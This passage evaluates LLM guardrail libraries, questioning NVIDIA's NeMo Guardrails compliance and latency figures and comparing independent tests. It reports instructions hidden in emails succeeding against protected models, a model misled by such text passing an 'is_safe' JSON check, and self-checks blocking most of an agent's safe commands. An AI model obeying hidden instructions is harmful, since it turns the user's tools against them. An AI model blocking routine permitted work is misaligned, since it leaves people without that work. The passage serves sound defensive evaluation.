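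This result comes from the vendor, NVIDIA, which wrote the policies, assembled the 215 interactions, and chose the judge. NVIDIA recommends running the judge several times and having people label the interactions on which its verdicts differ. Repeated runs won't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time, so NVIDIA also advises comparing its verdicts with a small set labelled by hand. The post doesn't report how often the judge and the human labels agreed.

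It also gives no results for individual policies and no false-block rate. Topic control added almost 10 percentage points, which suggests that many of the test interactions were off-topic questions. With fewer such questions, the same check would have added less. If each interaction counts once, the 1.1 per cent failure rate represents only two or three failures in 215 interactions, so the true rate could be around 3 per cent even on similar interactions.

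The half-second delay may have been calculated rather than measured. NVIDIA's tool can report "expected latencies", which it calculates from a fixed time per model call plus a time for each token, excluding network delays and server load. The post doesn't specify whether its figures come from this formula, but they vary little. Without guardrails, responses took 0.91 seconds on average, and 95 per cent took no more than 0.97 seconds.

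NVIDIA's product page advertises "over 1.4x" better compliance in one place and 1.5 times in another, with up to five guardrails and about half a second of delay. These figures must come from a different test, because a system that complies 75 per cent of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.33. A 1.5-fold improvement requires a starting rate of 67 per cent or less. The page doesn't describe the data or the labelling, so a developer can't tell whether the gain would apply elsewhere.

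The tool is still useful to a developer who supplies the shop's own policies and traffic and looks at each policy separately. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* describes a similar tool in OpenAI's toolkit, which tests each configured stage and reports precision at chosen levels of recall (the share of violations caught). NVIDIA's compliance rate doesn't show precision.

### Independent comparisons

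Few independent comparisons of whole guardrail libraries exist. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) stated that nobody had formally evaluated the security tools built to defend language models. Much of the research since then compares guard models instead. *TRACE* (2026) measures the miss and false-block rates of 18 such models. These rates help a developer choose a guard model, but they don't show whether a library runs the model on the right text or acts on its verdict.

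One exception is *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a March 2026 blog post by zihaoliu. It compares a carefully written system prompt with Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, using 500 prompts for each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model and GPT-5 as the judge.

| | Prompt only | Guardrails AI | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests that succeeded | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions hidden in emails that succeeded | 28.9% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
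| Good requests blocked | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |

Neither NeMo Guardrails nor Guardrails AI made much difference to direct requests, because the model refused almost all of them anyway. NeMo Guardrails stopped nearly two thirds of the hidden instructions that the prompt alone failed to stop, but used 65 per cent more tokens. Guardrails AI failed to run in 1.6 per cent of cases, while NeMo Guardrails, which retried failed calls up to five times, ran in every case.

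The result for Guardrails AI reflects how zihaoliu configured it. The test required the model to fill in a field called `is_safe` and used the library only to check that the answer was valid JSON. A model misled by a hidden instruction will write "true" in that field, and its answer will pass the check. The test therefore doesn't cover Guardrails AI's content validators.

The post lists other limits of the test, including a single main model, public attack datasets and a judge whose verdicts were uncertain in 8 to 14 per cent of cases. The test is also one person's unreviewed work, and the description of its data is unclear, because the 250 hidden instructions, 110 direct requests and 250 good requests it mentions add up to 610 prompts rather than the 500 it reports.

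*AgentTrust* (2026) found that the self-check in NeMo Guardrails blocked 96.2 per cent of an agent's safe commands, including routine ones such as `git status`. In zihaoliu's test, self-checks in the same library blocked none of 241 good requests. The two tests used different prompts, judge models and content. The prompt in zihaoliu's test explicitly allowed factual questions and words with harmless second meanings. The *AgentTrust* prompt came from the makers of a competing tool, which the paper presents.

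The false-block rate of NeMo Guardrails was 0 per cent in one configuration and 96.2 per cent in another, so neither figure describes the library as a whole. Anyone comparing libraries has to publish the prompts, thresholds and judge models they used. The shop should then repeat the test with the configuration it plans to use.
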